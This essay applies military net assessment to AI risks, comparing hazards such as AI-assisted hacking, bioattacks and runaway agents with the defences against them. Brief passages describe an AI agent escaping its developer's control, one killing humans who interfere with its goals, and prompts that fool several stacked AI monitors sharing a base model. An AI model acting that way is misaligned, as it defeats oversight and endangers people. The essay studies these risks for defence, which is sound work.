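# Net assessment of AI risks: weighing hazards against defences

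## What net assessment adds to a list of hazards

Net assessment is a method of strategic analysis in which analysts compare a threat with the capabilities available to oppose it, then describe the balance and how it is changing. US officials developed it in the early 1970s to follow their country's military competition with the Soviet Union. The same comparison fits several harms that people fear from artificial intelligence (AI): AI-assisted break-ins to computer networks, biological attacks prepared with AI's help, and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that escape their operators' control. In each case people are also building defences, and the expected harm depends on those defences as well as on the danger.

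A list of hazards names what could go wrong and may rank the entries by how bad each would be. This is useful, but it does not show how much of the harm would get past existing defences.

### Power as a relation between two sides

The idea behind net assessment is older than the name. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973, spent the 1950s and 1960s as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall (1966) argued that analysts can estimate a country's military power only relative to that of another country or alliance. People often said that American forces were stronger in 1966 than in 1960, but Marshall was unsure what this meant because they had left out the growth of other countries' forces.

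Marshall was just as critical of the yearly handbooks that tabulated soldiers, divisions, bombers and budgets. He called such tables an "evasion of the problem" because they didn't show what one side's forces could do against the other's. The outcome of a war also depends on distance, bases, supply lines and skill. Skill helped Germany defeat French and British forces in 1940 that were roughly its equal on paper. Marshall even doubted that power is transitive, meaning that if country A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. The same doubt applies to AI. A screening system that stops most amateurs may do nothing against a trained biologist, so a single score for "the strength of biosecurity" means little unless the attacker is specified.

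Marshall held that a serious estimate needs a description of one's own forces, a description of the opponent's, and some way to calculate how they would fare against each other in specified situations. He also noticed that when the opponent bought bombers, planners tended to buy more bombers of their own instead of air defences, a habit he called the "symmetry syndrome". The equivalent mistake with AI would be to compare one company's model with another's and call the result a balance. The defence against a model that can write attack code consists of the people and tools that find and repair the flaws it would exploit.

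In *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, Skypek (2010) quotes two definitions that former staff of Marshall's office later gave. Eliot Cohen calls net assessment "the appraisal of military balances", and Stephen Rosen calls it "the analysis of the interaction of national security establishments in peacetime and war". Rosen's definition is more informative because "interaction" implies that each side watches the other and responds. Skypek identifies two features that distinguish the method from other kinds of defence analysis. First, the analyst studies "Red" (the adversary) and "Blue" (one's own side) together, usually through trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. Second, the analyst diagnoses the situation and leaves the choice of remedy to policymakers.

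Intelligence officers, who started from the Soviet side, had also seen the need to consider both sides. The CIA's *What Role Should Intelligence Play in US-Soviet Net Assessments?* (1977), a memorandum to the agency's director, admits that projections of Soviet forces "tend to be sterile" unless the reader also learns how the trends would affect Soviet capabilities against the United States. Its author was still wary, because the agency had tended to avoid exploring American options so as not to be drawn into making policy.

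So diagnosis and prescription are less distinct in practice than in Skypek's definition, but the distinction is still worth making. An assessor might find that attackers with AI now discover software flaws faster than firms repair them. A government would then have to weigh costs and values outside that comparison to decide whether to restrict the models, pay for the repairs or accept the losses.

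Marshall and his colleagues had rival states in mind, so applying net assessment to AI stretches the method. Skypek points to some precedent in Yee-Kuang Heng's 2007 work on adapting it to terrorism and insurgency. Accidents are harder to fit. A badly configured AI agent that deletes a hospital's records has no strategy or doctrine, so the interaction that Rosen stressed is absent, leaving only the comparison of danger with defence.

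### Gross risk and residual risk

Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, explains "net" by comparison with business accounts, where a firm subtracts its costs from its gross revenue to get its net earnings. A similar subtraction is possible for risk, given a few definitions.

A *hazard* is anything that could cause serious harm, whether or not someone intends it. A *threat* is a hazard that comes from an agent, human or artificial, that can adapt to defences. For example, a virus that could leak from a laboratory is a hazard, while a group that sets out to make and release it is both a hazard and a threat. *Defensive capability* is everything that prevents, detects, contains or repairs the harm, including nurses, inspectors and institutions as well as technology. *Gross risk* is the expected harm from a hazard if there were no defences, where expected harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied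 by its probability. *Residual risk* is the expected harm that remains with the existing defences in place.

If gross risk is G, and defences stop a share e of it, the residual risk is

R = G × (1 − e).

The numbers in the following table are invented, and serve only to show what the subtraction can do to a ranking.

| Invented example | Gross loss (G) | Share stopped (e) | Residual loss (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
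| Hazard A | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Hazard B | 20 | 10% | 18 |

A's gross loss is five times B's, but after counting defences, B does more than three times the harm of A. An official who funded defences according to gross loss would spend heavily on A, which others had already largely contained.

The reversal depends on that 95%, however, because A stays below B only while its defences stop more than 82% of the loss. If an inspector finds that the true figure is 80%, A leaves a residual loss of 20 and ranks first again. Strong defences also make the result sensitive to small changes. If A's defences drop from 95% to 90%, its residual loss doubles from 5 to 10. The same five-point drop in B's defences adds only 1 unit of loss. A low residual risk is therefore no reason to stop paying for the defences that produced it.

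The formula treats e as a constant, which is reasonable for an earthquake but less so for a threat, because attackers can adapt to a defence. A thief who finds the door locked tries the window, so the share of attacks that a defence stopped last year may be a poor guide to the share it will stop next year.

G can be wrong too. Bracken describes how RAND analysts in the 1950s overestimated Soviet nuclear striking power. The engines of the Soviet Bison and Bear bombers were so unreliable that few of the aircraft could have reached the United States, but only a handful of intelligence officers knew this, and secrecy rules kept them from telling RAND. The analysts' estimate was therefore too high even before they subtracted American air defences. Similarly, an AI model's high score on a test of hacking skill does not show how many of its attacks would reach their targets in practice.

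### Vulnerability and the critics of hazard lists

The same hazard harms some societies more than others. *Vulnerability* means the background conditions that make a society more likely to be harmed, such as a power grid with one critical hub or a food supply that depends on a few staple crops. The concept is now central to a dispute among scholars of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

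Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, complain that their field too often treats the study of risks as the study of hazards. They borrow a formula from research on natural disasters:

Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure.

Hazard here means an external source of danger, vulnerability means a weakness inside human systems, and exposure means where the two meet. A major earthquake becomes a risk only if there are buildings or institutions it can bring down (vulnerability) and they stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). Liu and colleagues assign no units or values to the three terms, so the formula can't be used to calculate risk. It does show that a government that cannot stop an earthquake can still reduce the risk by strengthening buildings and influencing where people live.

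They worry that success against spectacular hazards may produce only "symbolic" safety. People could defeat a pandemic or avert a nuclear war, believe themselves out of danger, and then succumb to social strife or the collapse of ecosystems a few decades later. They think the focus on superintelligence (a system more capable than any human) has drawn attention away from less direct routes to disaster. One of their examples is a defence, surveillance with advanced AI, which might catch a group engineering a pandemic. The same surveillance might also give a totalitarian government accurate targets for repression, or destabilise nuclear deterrence by revealing weapons that their owners had thought hidden.

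Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the best-known texts on existential risk pick out a few hazards (engineered pandemics, artificial general intelligence, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids) without explaining why these belong together or how to compare them. They want assessors to consider hazard, vulnerability, exposure and response, and to trace how one failure sets off another. Someone working from a list of hazards will look for a volcanic super-eruption, but a smaller eruption near critical infrastructure could also be catastrophic. "Response" covers the harm that countermeasures do. They give the example of a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or a solar flare shut the scheme down for long, the suppressed warming would return quickly.

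The simple formula for residual risk needs correcting for that last determinant, because a defence can create dangers of its own. An assessor who counts only the harm such a defence prevents will overrate it.

Cremer and Kemp also object to how the lists rank hazards. Where evidence is scarce, they say, people rely on imagination, so speculative hazards such as AI can outrank climate change, for which there is far more data. They wrote this in 2021, and whether AI is still a speculative hazard has to be judged from experiments and incident records, but their objection to the method holds either way. They also argue that many scholars assume dangerous technology will arrive, and so give little thought to limiting people's exposure to it or to not building it.

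This criticism rests on argument and example, not on a trial in which the fuller method ranked dangers better than a list did. Cremer and Kemp expect a complex assessment to be harder to carry out but more accurate. Liu and colleagues are more cautious. They grant that their approach adds complexity and leave open whether the gains are worth it. Neither group wants to abandon the study of hazards, and Cremer and Kemp reject that idea outright. Liu and colleagues credit hazard researchers with finding a core group of dangers that could each be fatal alone, and accept that vulnerability hardly matters for a few of them. Sturdier institutions would not help, for example, if a physics experiment made our region of space uninhabitable. An AI system that no institution could resist, if one ever existed, would presumably fall into the same class, and the only defences worth counting would be those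 that act beforehand.

The two approaches also need consistent categories before they can be combined. Liu and colleagues class the lack of an asteroid defence as a vulnerability. An assessor who does the same and also enters a low value for e counts one gap twice. It is cleaner to keep vulnerability for background conditions and to put the missing defence under defensive capability. Net assessment also accounts for an opponent who studies the defences and changes plan, which a formula made for earthquakes does not.

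### What a list does better

The quickest way to learn about a danger is often to write it down and think about it for a few days. Bracken recalls a Pentagon briefing in the 1970s at which Herman Kahn, of the Hudson Institute, said that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When an incredulous official asked how that could be, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on the subject for a couple of days, and that this was more thought than the whole Department of Defense had given it.

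A full comparison, by contrast, is slow. In *National Security Study Memorandum 186*, Kissinger (1973) ordered the first national net assessment on President Nixon's behalf. He expected complete coverage of American and Soviet forces to take "a long period of time", and asked for a report on ground forces first. The CIA memorandum contains a similar warning that an integrated study of all forces, missions and objectives on both sides would overtax any single team.

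Bracken draws a more general lesson from Kahn's story. In large organisations the usual failure is that nobody has made an estimate, and finding the neglected problem often matters more than the method used to analyse it. A comparison doesn't prevent this failure, because it covers only the opponents the analyst has already thought of. Bracken writes that General Motors understood Ford and Chrysler very well in the 1970s but missed Toyota and Nissan.

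Another merit of lists is that they give no credit to untested defences. The CIA memorandum records a complaint from the president's intelligence advisers that the estimates of 1974 and 1975 looked like comprehensive net assessments but covered the Blue side only partly and inadequately. Such a half-finished comparison can be worse than none, because readers mistake the balance for a finding. A list in effect sets e at zero for every hazard. That is too pessimistic where good defences exist, but for a new danger it may be closer to the truth than a hopeful guess. If nobody had tested the defences against the invented hazard A, an honest assessor would have to report a residual loss somewhere between 5 and 100, a range too wide to show whether A or B comes first.

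It therefore makes sense to list the hazards first, then weigh each one against its defences where evidence about those defences exists or could be gathered.

### Three questions for AI risks

Marshall wanted net assessment to answer plain questions for senior officials. Skypek quotes them from an April 1973 memorandum: whether the United States has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting worse or better, and what causes it. Kissinger's order that September likewise called for an assessment of the state of the competition, its trends, and the areas of advantage and disadvantage. For AI, the corresponding questions are how large the hazard is, how well the defence works, and whether the hazard is growing faster than the defence is improving.

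The question about speed can overturn the answers to the other two. Suppose that the gross loss from invented hazard A doubles every year while the defences against it still stop 95%, and that nothing changes for B. A's residual loss rises from 5 to 10 after one year and to 20 after two, by which time it has overtaken B's. To hold A's residual loss at 5, the defenders would have to stop 97.5% after one year and 98.75% after two, halving the share that gets through each time the hazard doubles. Seeing which side is gaining requires repeating the same measurements in the same way, because measuring both sides once, however carefully, would miss the change.

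## Models that set a threat against its defences

The formula for residual risk, R = G × (1 − e), represents all the defences with a single number, e, the share of the harm that they stop. To tell whether e is 95% or 80%, an assessor has to examine how each defence can fail.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals try to break into a company's network 1,000 times a year. Each attempt has to get past an email filter, then a login check, then staff who watch for odd behaviour inside the network, and each of these misses one attempt in ten. If a miss at one layer makes a miss at the next no more likely, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If a successful break-in costs £2 million, then

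expected loss = attempts × chance that every layer fails × harm = 1,000 × 0.001 × £2 million = £2 million a year.

Without the layers the loss would be £2 billion, so e is 99.9%. AI could change any of the three factors. Cheap automation raises the number of attempts, more convincing messages raise the share that the filter misses, and a program that quickly searches stolen files raises the harm from each attempt that gets through. The company can also use AI to lower the same factors.

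An average of one break-in a year does not mean exactly one every year. *Defense in Depth* (2019), a mathematical study of layered defences, relates the number of layers to the chance of at least one breach. For N attempts against n layers, each failing with probability p, that chance is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

The company's chance of a breach is 63%. If AI lets the criminals make ten times as many attempts, a breach becomes almost certain, but a fourth independent layer that also misses one attempt in ten brings the chance back to 63%. A defender's budget limits how many layers it can add. In the study's worked example, the best use of a fixed budget was a modest number of medium-strength layers. Spending the same money on more layers or stronger ones made a breach more likely.

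Multiplication suits defences that block intruders. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) contrasts this "blockade" with a strategy of delay, in which the layers only need to slow intruders until defenders find and remove them. Three obstacles that each take an intruder four days to pass are enough if staff notice break-ins within ten days. An AI agent that passed each obstacle in three hours would be past all three in nine hours, and the obstacles would help very little unless detection also sped up.

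### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the same multiplication to disasters that could end humanity. Their layers follow the course of a disaster. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe starts, response keeps a catastrophe from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or ruling out recovery. They write c for the chance that a danger gets past prevention, g for the chance that it then gets past response, and e for the chance that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is

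p = c × g × e.

(This e is a chance of failure, the opposite of the e in the formula for residual risk.)

If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, p is 1%. Halving any one of these probabilities halves p. Cutting c by ten percentage points, to 10%, therefore halves p, but cutting g by ten points, to 40%, reduces p by only a fifth. So Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which probability they can halve the most times with their money. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and hard to reduce, because an impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead. Where every layer of defence has a decent chance of stopping the danger, they recommend funding all three, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. They add that this holds only for a fairly large budget, since a small one may run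 out while the best layer is still the best one to fund.

Their rule minimises the chance of extinction and nothing else. Most of the harm that people fear from AI-assisted attacks would fall well short of that, and once lesser harms count, the layers are no longer interchangeable. Let H1 be the harm of a local catastrophe, H2 the further harm if it becomes global, and H3 the further harm of extinction. Then

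expected loss = c × (H1 + g × (H2 + e × H3)).

Halving c halves the whole sum, while halving e reduces only the last term. An assessor who also cares about ordinary disasters should therefore give prevention more weight than the halving rule does.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also point out that resilience is weaker against a deliberate agent than against a virus or a dust cloud, because someone who wants no survivors can work out where people would shelter. Their example is an AI agent that kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives.

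### Where the next pound does most good

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open how to divide money between different dangers. Money should go first where it reduces expected loss the most, which is often not the hazard with the largest residual risk. Suppose one hazard still causes £100 million of expected loss a year, and each extra £1 million of spending lowers this by 1%. Another causes £20 million a year, and each extra £1 million halves it. The first £1 million would save £1 million a year if spent on the larger hazard and £10 million if spent on the smaller.

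The advantage of spending on the smaller hazard does not last. The second million saves £5 million, the third £2.5 million, the fourth £1.25 million and the fifth only £625,000, so the fifth million should go to the larger hazard. An official needs an estimate of how the residual risk would change with spending, which is harder to get than an estimate of the risk itself. Ranking hazards by residual risk is better than ranking them by gross risk, but it doesn't provide that estimate.

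### When one failure disables every layer

The calculation so far depends on the layers failing independently. A *common-cause failure* is one event or weakness that disables several defences at once. Take three layers that each stop 90% of attacks on an ordinary day, and suppose that in 2% of cases some shared cause disables all of them. The share that gets through is

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098,

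or about 2.1%, against 0.1% without the shared cause. That is 21 times as much harm. Better layers hardly help: if each one stopped 99% on an ordinary day, 2.0% of attacks would still get through. So would a fourth layer with the same weakness. A fourth layer that the shared cause could not touch, and that stopped 90%, would cut the total to about 0.2%.

The formula p = c × g × e still holds here because its probabilities are conditional, so g is the chance of failure given that prevention has already failed. The error comes from estimating those terms from separate tests. In this example, the last layer stops only about 30% of the attacks that get past the other two, because two failures in a row are a strong sign that the shared cause is at work. Testing that layer alone, with the shared cause absent, would have given a figure of 90%.

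Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra flights there, and the congestion forced the airport to stop using separate routes for taxiing and take-off, its usual safeguard. The equivalent in computer networks is the compromise of a supplier. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, a game-theory paper on cyber defence, notes that in attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, the compromise passes automatically from the supplier to its customers. Each customer's own defences against direct attack give little protection at that stage.

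AI-based defences look especially prone to failing together. A developer might use one model to screen users' requests, another to watch what an AI agent does, and a third to check the logs for signs of misuse. If all three are built from the same base model, wording that misleads the first may well mislead the others. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, cite evidence that later training can disrupt the safety behaviour developers built into a model. A bad update to the base model could therefore weaken all three defences.

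Using models of different origin should reduce the overlap, and so should adding a check that involves no language model, such as a hard limit on which files an agent can open. Testers can't work out the size of the overlap from separate scores for each layer, so they have to attack all the layers together, many times. If a shared weakness appears in 2% of cases, a tester who runs 50 joint attacks still has a 36% chance of never encountering it.

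### Attackers who choose

The shared weakness turns up by chance 2% of the time, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. Multiplication can mislead here because the numbers being multiplied depend on what the attacker knows.

US agencies have long used a product of this kind. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, gives a widely used version:

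Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

Terrorism analysts usually use "threat" to mean the probability of an attack and "vulnerability" to mean the probability that an attack succeeds. This is narrower than the sense of "vulnerability" used so far, which covered background conditions. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms, that its risk estimates do not add up properly across targets, that its scores cannot show how best to divide a budget, and that its inputs are subjective and ambiguous.

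Multiplying the probability of an attack by the probability that the defence fails can underestimate the risk if the two are correlated. Suppose a guard is away on half of all nights and thieves come on half of all nights. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of a successful theft on a quarter of nights. But if the thieves watch the building and come only when the guard is away, they succeed on half of all nights, twice the estimate, even though both probabilities were correct.

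In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Brown and Cox give an example of how a defender's best plan changes when the attacker is better informed. A terrorist group can attack target A, with a 30% chance of success, or target B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. Under the usual analysis, the defender should protect B, because the attackers are more likely to succeed there. But the attackers may be able to find out beforehand whether the plan against B would work. If so, they attack B the six times in ten that it would, and try A the other four. Protecting B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

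The gap grows if the attackers can investigate both targets. On Brown and Cox's figures, protecting B alone then leaves 342,000 expected deaths, against 144,000 with a split budget. If the attackers can investigate neither, protecting B is better, with 60,000 expected deaths against 120,000. A defender who doesn't know what the attackers can investigate therefore risks far fewer deaths by splitting the budget. This is the reasoning behind the "robust" approach that Brown and Cox favour, in which the defender considers everything the attackers might know and chooses the plan whose worst result is least bad.

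Past records can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox give an invented history of two types of attack.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with type B. Type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers have preferred it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against type A, and if this pushes attackers towards type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. This matters for AI because a model that gave ordinary attackers some of the skill of elite ones would change the mix of attackers behind the totals, and last year's success rates would no longer apply.

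Barry Ezell, one of the formula's defenders, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the alternatives would work at full scale. In their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. They are right on both points, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula fails in practice. Cox prefers two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses among the defences. But these models require some idea of what the attacker wants and can do, which may be hard to establish for a terrorist group and harder for an AI agent.

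### When both sides invest more

Attackers also decide how hard to try. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who at first responds to a defender's spending by spending more. Once the defender's spending passes a certain level, the returns no longer justify this and the attacker cuts back. At a higher level, the paper's "price of deterrence", the attacker gives up altogether. A defender who spends more but stops too early may therefore provoke a greater effort from the attacker.

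Bono adds that attackers spend some of their effort on undoing the defences already in place. If a firm becomes good at detection, intruders invest in evasion, and if it becomes good at sorting alarms, they flood it with alarms. His formula for the chance q of a breach is

q = q0 × h / (q0 × h + (1 − q0) × (1 + m)),

where q0 is the chance before either side uses AI, h is how much AI strengthens the attack, and m is how much the defender's AI adds to the defence. With q0 at 20%, no AI on the attacker's side (h = 1) and m = 3, the chance of a breach falls to about 6%. If the attacker's AI doubles the strength of attacks, it rises to 11%. If the same AI also halves what the defender's AI adds, it rises to nearly 17%, and the defender has lost most of what the investment had gained. These inputs are invented, and the shape of Bono's curve is an assumption that he has not fitted to data on breaches.

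A large firm has many places where an intruder could try to get in, and attackers gain as the number grows because the defender's effort is spread thinner. Bono's main result is that the number no longer matters if a warning sign at one place fully informs detection at all the others. He suspects that firms spend too much on private protection, which partly diverts attackers to someone else, and too little on pooling warnings. He argues for this suspicion only informally, without deriving it as he does the main result.

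The *offence-defence balance* is how much effort an attacker needs to succeed, compared with the effort a defender needs to stop the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens to it when both sides' efforts grow together. Their cyber example concerns "zero days", flaws in software that its developers and users don't know about. Let the software contain N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and repairs D, each searching at random. The attacker can use the flaws that the defender missed, on average

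A × (N − D) / N.

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results.

| Flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attacker and defender both search little, they seldom find the same flaws, so extra searching by both mostly helps the attacker. When both search a lot, the defender finds nearly everything and leaves little to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps along its border and a large one fills them. They do not expect the pattern everywhere, and doubt that missile defence meets the conditions for it.

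In the model, better AI tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort on both sides, so they could help attackers for some years and defenders afterwards. This changes if the two sides find the same flaws. If attacker and defender use similar tools and both find the same 50 flaws, the attacker has nothing left to use once the defender has repaired them. This kind of similarity helps the defender, although similarity among the defender's own layers is dangerous. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous.

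*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag behind in security, objects that the result assumes companies actually invest. This is a strong objection. If an attacker with a new AI tool finds 90 of the 100 flaws while a small hospital's supplier repairs 10, the formula leaves 81 usable flaws, far worse than anything in the table. Leading technology firms could reach the favourable end of the curve while their customers remain at the unfavourable end.

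Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Majumdar and Chavan show how much the outcome for AI systems depends on this assumption. If a system has a fixed number N of possible attacks, each with at least a chance ε of discovery in every round of testing, and if repairs work and stay in place, defenders will eventually close all of them. They need at most ln(N / 0.01) / ε rounds to be 99% sure that they have. For 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of discovery per weekly round, that is 231 weeks, or almost four and a half years. With a 20% chance, it is 58 weeks. But when developers let a model read longer documents or use new tools, they make new attacks possible. Defenders may then eventually close each attack but never have all of them closed at once.

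### What AI might shift

All these models take their inputs as given. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, try to identify what determines the inputs for a particular AI system, and name six factors:

- its raw capability, both how many fields it covers and how good it is in each
- who has access to it, and under what controls
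- how easily people can modify it or move its abilities into another model
- how its developer releases it and how it spreads
- its safeguards
- the social and technical setting in which people use it

Several of these factors fit fairly directly into the layered model. Access and release affect the number of attempts, capability affects the chance that each layer fails, and ease of modification affects whether the developer's own safeguards still count as a layer. Most of the factors can help both attackers and defenders. Openly available models let hospitals and small firms build defences, but they also lower the barrier for criminals. A model's deep skill in biology can help researchers discover treatments or help someone design a harmful agent. Corsi and colleagues nonetheless think that offence often has a natural advantage, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than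 protecting everything. Their list doesn't weight the factors, so two assessors could agree on all six and still disagree about the balance.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments from the literature on computer attacks that defenders have the advantage, and nine that attackers do. The arguments for defence are that defenders shape the network under attack, can watch it, can put their own resources there, and can recover from damage, while attackers have to get through every layer, need time to do so, risk escalation, lack legitimacy, and are outnumbered. The arguments for offence are that attackers need only one success, choose whom to strike, when, and for what purpose, and find targets easily, while defenders have to keep their systems running reliably, work under more bureaucracy, and suffer from weaknesses that many systems share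 or that spread from one system to the next.

Some of these arguments describe different parts of the same formula, even though they seem to contradict each other. "Attackers must get through every layer" corresponds to the exponent n in the chance of a breach, and "attackers need only one success" corresponds to the exponent N. Which exponent matters more depends on the numbers, and AI can raise either.

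Lohn concludes that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single verdict on whether AI will favour attack or defence. He lists 44 effects that he expects, and calls his evaluations preliminary. He also thinks it more useful to ask how AI will shift the balance than to settle where it stands now, which scholars have disputed for decades. This is sensible advice for policy, but an assessor who wants to know the residual risk still needs the starting point. The balance also depends on the parties. It differs, for example, between a government agency with a permanent security team and a school with none, even when the same criminals attack both with the same model.

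### How long the defence has to arrive

A defence that will work next year stops nothing this year. Dangerous abilities usually appear first in a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, which its developer can monitor and restrict. Later, cheaper models acquire the same ability and anyone can use it. The time between the first appearance and wide availability is the *adaptation window*, and it gives a simple measure of danger:

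exposure = time needed to build the defence − adaptation window.

If hospitals need nine months to patch their systems against a new kind of attack, and the window before attackers can use it lasts five months, the hospitals are exposed for four months. This assumes that they start patching on the day the ability appears. A two-month delay in noticing it would leave them exposed for six months. They are not exposed if they finish patching before the window closes.

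In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues argue for reducing the harm that follows once an ability has spread, as well as controlling which systems developers build and who can use them. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, proposed in 2025 that governments use the interval before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. Both proposals rely on adaptive capacity, the ability to change policies and systems over months or years so that a hazard does less harm. Coping capacity, the resources for responding to and recovering from a shock as it happens, matters during the months when society is still exposed. An assessment needs separate entries for the two because, in Majumdar and Chavan's simulations, faster repair can shorten the time an intruder spends inside a system without making a break-in any less likely.

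One objection is that the window may be too short to be useful. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined test results for more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the model size needed to reach a fixed score had fallen about tenfold in a year. If that pace continued, an ability that first appeared in a model ten times too large for ordinary equipment would reach such equipment in about a year, and one in a model a hundred times too large would take about two. Puri warns that developers may tune models to the tests, so a small model may be less useful than its score suggests, and the true window may be longer. The measured lag between closed models and *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, is a more direct guide to the window's length.

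Toner's idea can still hold when the window is short, because exposure is the difference between patching time and the window. If AI tools cut the hospitals' patching time from nine months to six, a five-month window leaves one month of exposure instead of four. If the window also shrinks to two months, exposure returns to four. Much of a defender's delay also has nothing to do with finding the flaw, so a faster search does little for a hospital that can test new software only twice a year. Bono notes that defenders, unlike attackers, have to turn a discovery into a change that is safe for systems they can't switch off.

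Extra time also helps defenders less where the attacker's task is inherently easier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A lead of several months would not help much if defenders used it to try to design a cure, but it might help if governments used it for measures that work against many agents, such as protective equipment or checks on who can order genetic material.

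There may be no window for building defences against one of these dangers, an AI agent that escapes its operators' control. Criminals can use an ability only after it spreads, but an agent can escape control inside the company that built it, on the day the ability appears. Exposure then lasts for as long as the defence takes to build, unless the developer finishes the defence before running the model.

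## How the Pentagon compared forces, and how well it worked

The models of layered defence used invented figures. Cold War analysts in and around the Pentagon had real ones, because satellites and spies could count much of what the Soviet side owned. They still disagreed about who would win a war, for reasons that apply to any comparison of a threat with a defence.

### Trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios

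Skypek illustrates long-term trends, the first of his four elements, with an invented country called Green. For ten years, Green buys combat aircraft but can't afford precision munitions for them. Then its economy grows and it buys the munitions. Green's air power jumps even though it has the same number of aircraft, and an analyst who had followed both its budget and its purchases could have predicted the jump.

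A trend also needs a starting level to show which side is ahead. In the early 1970s the US Navy prepared its own net assessment, with charts that showed it declining relative to the Soviet Navy. Marshall objected in *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment* (1974), a memorandum to the admiral responsible, that the charts gave only relative trends and couldn't show that the Soviets had reached parity.

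Doctrine is the way a force plans to fight, and it affects how useful the same equipment is. The Navy wanted to protect supply ships sailing to Europe so that American troops could fight for as long as Soviet ones. Marshall replied that, judging by Soviet supplies in Europe, the Soviets were planning for a war of a few weeks. In such a war, airlift might matter more than shipping, and he asked whether the ships would make much difference even in a 90-day war.

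Asymmetries are differences that give one side an advantage. The Soviet Navy had the easier job of disrupting the other side's operations, while the American one had to keep sea lanes open and support troops overseas, so the United States might have been at a disadvantage even with an equal fleet. The U.S. Navy's charts hid this by matching platforms one for one, such as an aircraft carrier against a missile ship, and they left out submarines armed with torpedoes. On these charts, one new American missile, the Harpoon, dramatically reversed the balance. Marshall asked whether the Soviets would "stand still and let this happen to them". He suggested plotting how many tons of explosive each side could deliver at each distance, which would at least put carriers and missile ships on the same scale.

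Scenarios test how the balance might play out, often in a wargame where a Red team and a Blue team make decisions and a Control team acts as umpire. One purpose is to prevent "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. Scenarios can also make a danger vivid to people in charge. In January 1956 President Eisenhower wrote in his diary about two imagined nuclear wars, which resulted in economic collapse for at least six months and left about 65% of Americans needing medical care that most would have no chance of getting.

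Researchers can use a game to explore what players do within its premise, but not to check the premise. RAND's *A Political-Military Game of Protracted Conventional War in Europe* (1990) describes a game that researchers played in 1987 about a long war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The game was set in 1993, by which time the Warsaw Pact no longer existed.

### France in 1940

The fall of France is the usual example of why equipment counts can mislead. Skypek writes that the Allies had the advantage in men and tanks over the western front as a whole, yet Germany beat them in six weeks. He credits German doctrine, saying that the way Germany used its tanks and troops cancelled the Allied advantage.

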